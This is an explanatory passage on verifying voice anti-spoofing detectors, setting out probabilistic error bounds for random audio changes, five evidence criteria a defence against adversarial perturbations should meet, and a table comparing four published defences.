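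Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, certified an actual spoofing detector, which combines the self-supervised encoder wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. Their guarantee concerns random changes. Let Z be the probability the detector assigns to the correct class after a random transformation, so that it errs when Z is below 1/2. For any negative t,

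P(Z < 1/2) ≤ E[exp(t(Z − 1/2))],

because every error adds more than 1 to the average on the right and every other case adds something positive. They estimated that average from up to 20,000 random versions of each recording and added a safety margin.

For a low-pass filter with a random cutoff between 2,500 and 3,000 hertz, the bound on the chance of error was below 0.1% for 98% of 300 test recordings. For background noise 15 to 30 decibels below the speech, only about 35% of recordings had a bound that low. Other bounds covered the error on new speech from whole synthesisers. For the commercial ElevenLabs system, the bound was 33%, or 20% after fine-tuning on some of its output. These are upper limits, so the true error rates may be much lower.

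A bound that holds for random changes does not protect against a change an attacker chooses. In the 64,000-weight example, the attacker's change shifts the score about 250 times as far as a typical random change of the same size, so a recording could easily pass this kind of verification and still be open to attack.

### The least a defence should pass

A claim that a defence stops small perturbations needs at least five pieces of evidence:

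1. **A stated budget.** The developer should give it for the waveform, as a limit per sample or an L2 size, together with the signal-to-noise ratio.
2. **A listening test.** Listeners should compare perturbed and original recordings at that budget, including the louder perturbations that an adaptive attack may need.
3. **An adaptive attack.** The attacker should know the whole defence, compute gradients through it, average over any randomness and use an approximation where no gradient exists. With an unlimited budget, the attack should always succeed.
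4. **An unseen attack.** At least one attack should differ in kind from those used to design the defence, such as a filter if the developer trained against added noise.
5. **The clean error.** The developer should report false alarms and missed spoofs on unperturbed recordings, with the defence switched on and the threshold fixed beforehand.

None of the four defences below has all five.

| Defence | Budget | Listening test | Adaptive attack | Unseen attack | Clean error |
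|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, Wu and colleagues | Spectrogram only | In an earlier study | None | None | Not given with a filter |
| Added noise, Chen | 0.00025 per sample | None | None on the noise | None | EER of 6.6% |
| Part against whole, Yang and colleagues | No limit | None | Broken by Tramèr and colleagues | Two attack methods | Only as part of the AUC |
| Prosody, Warren and colleagues | Up to 0.005 per sample | None | None | Transfer from RawNet2 | EER of 24.7% |
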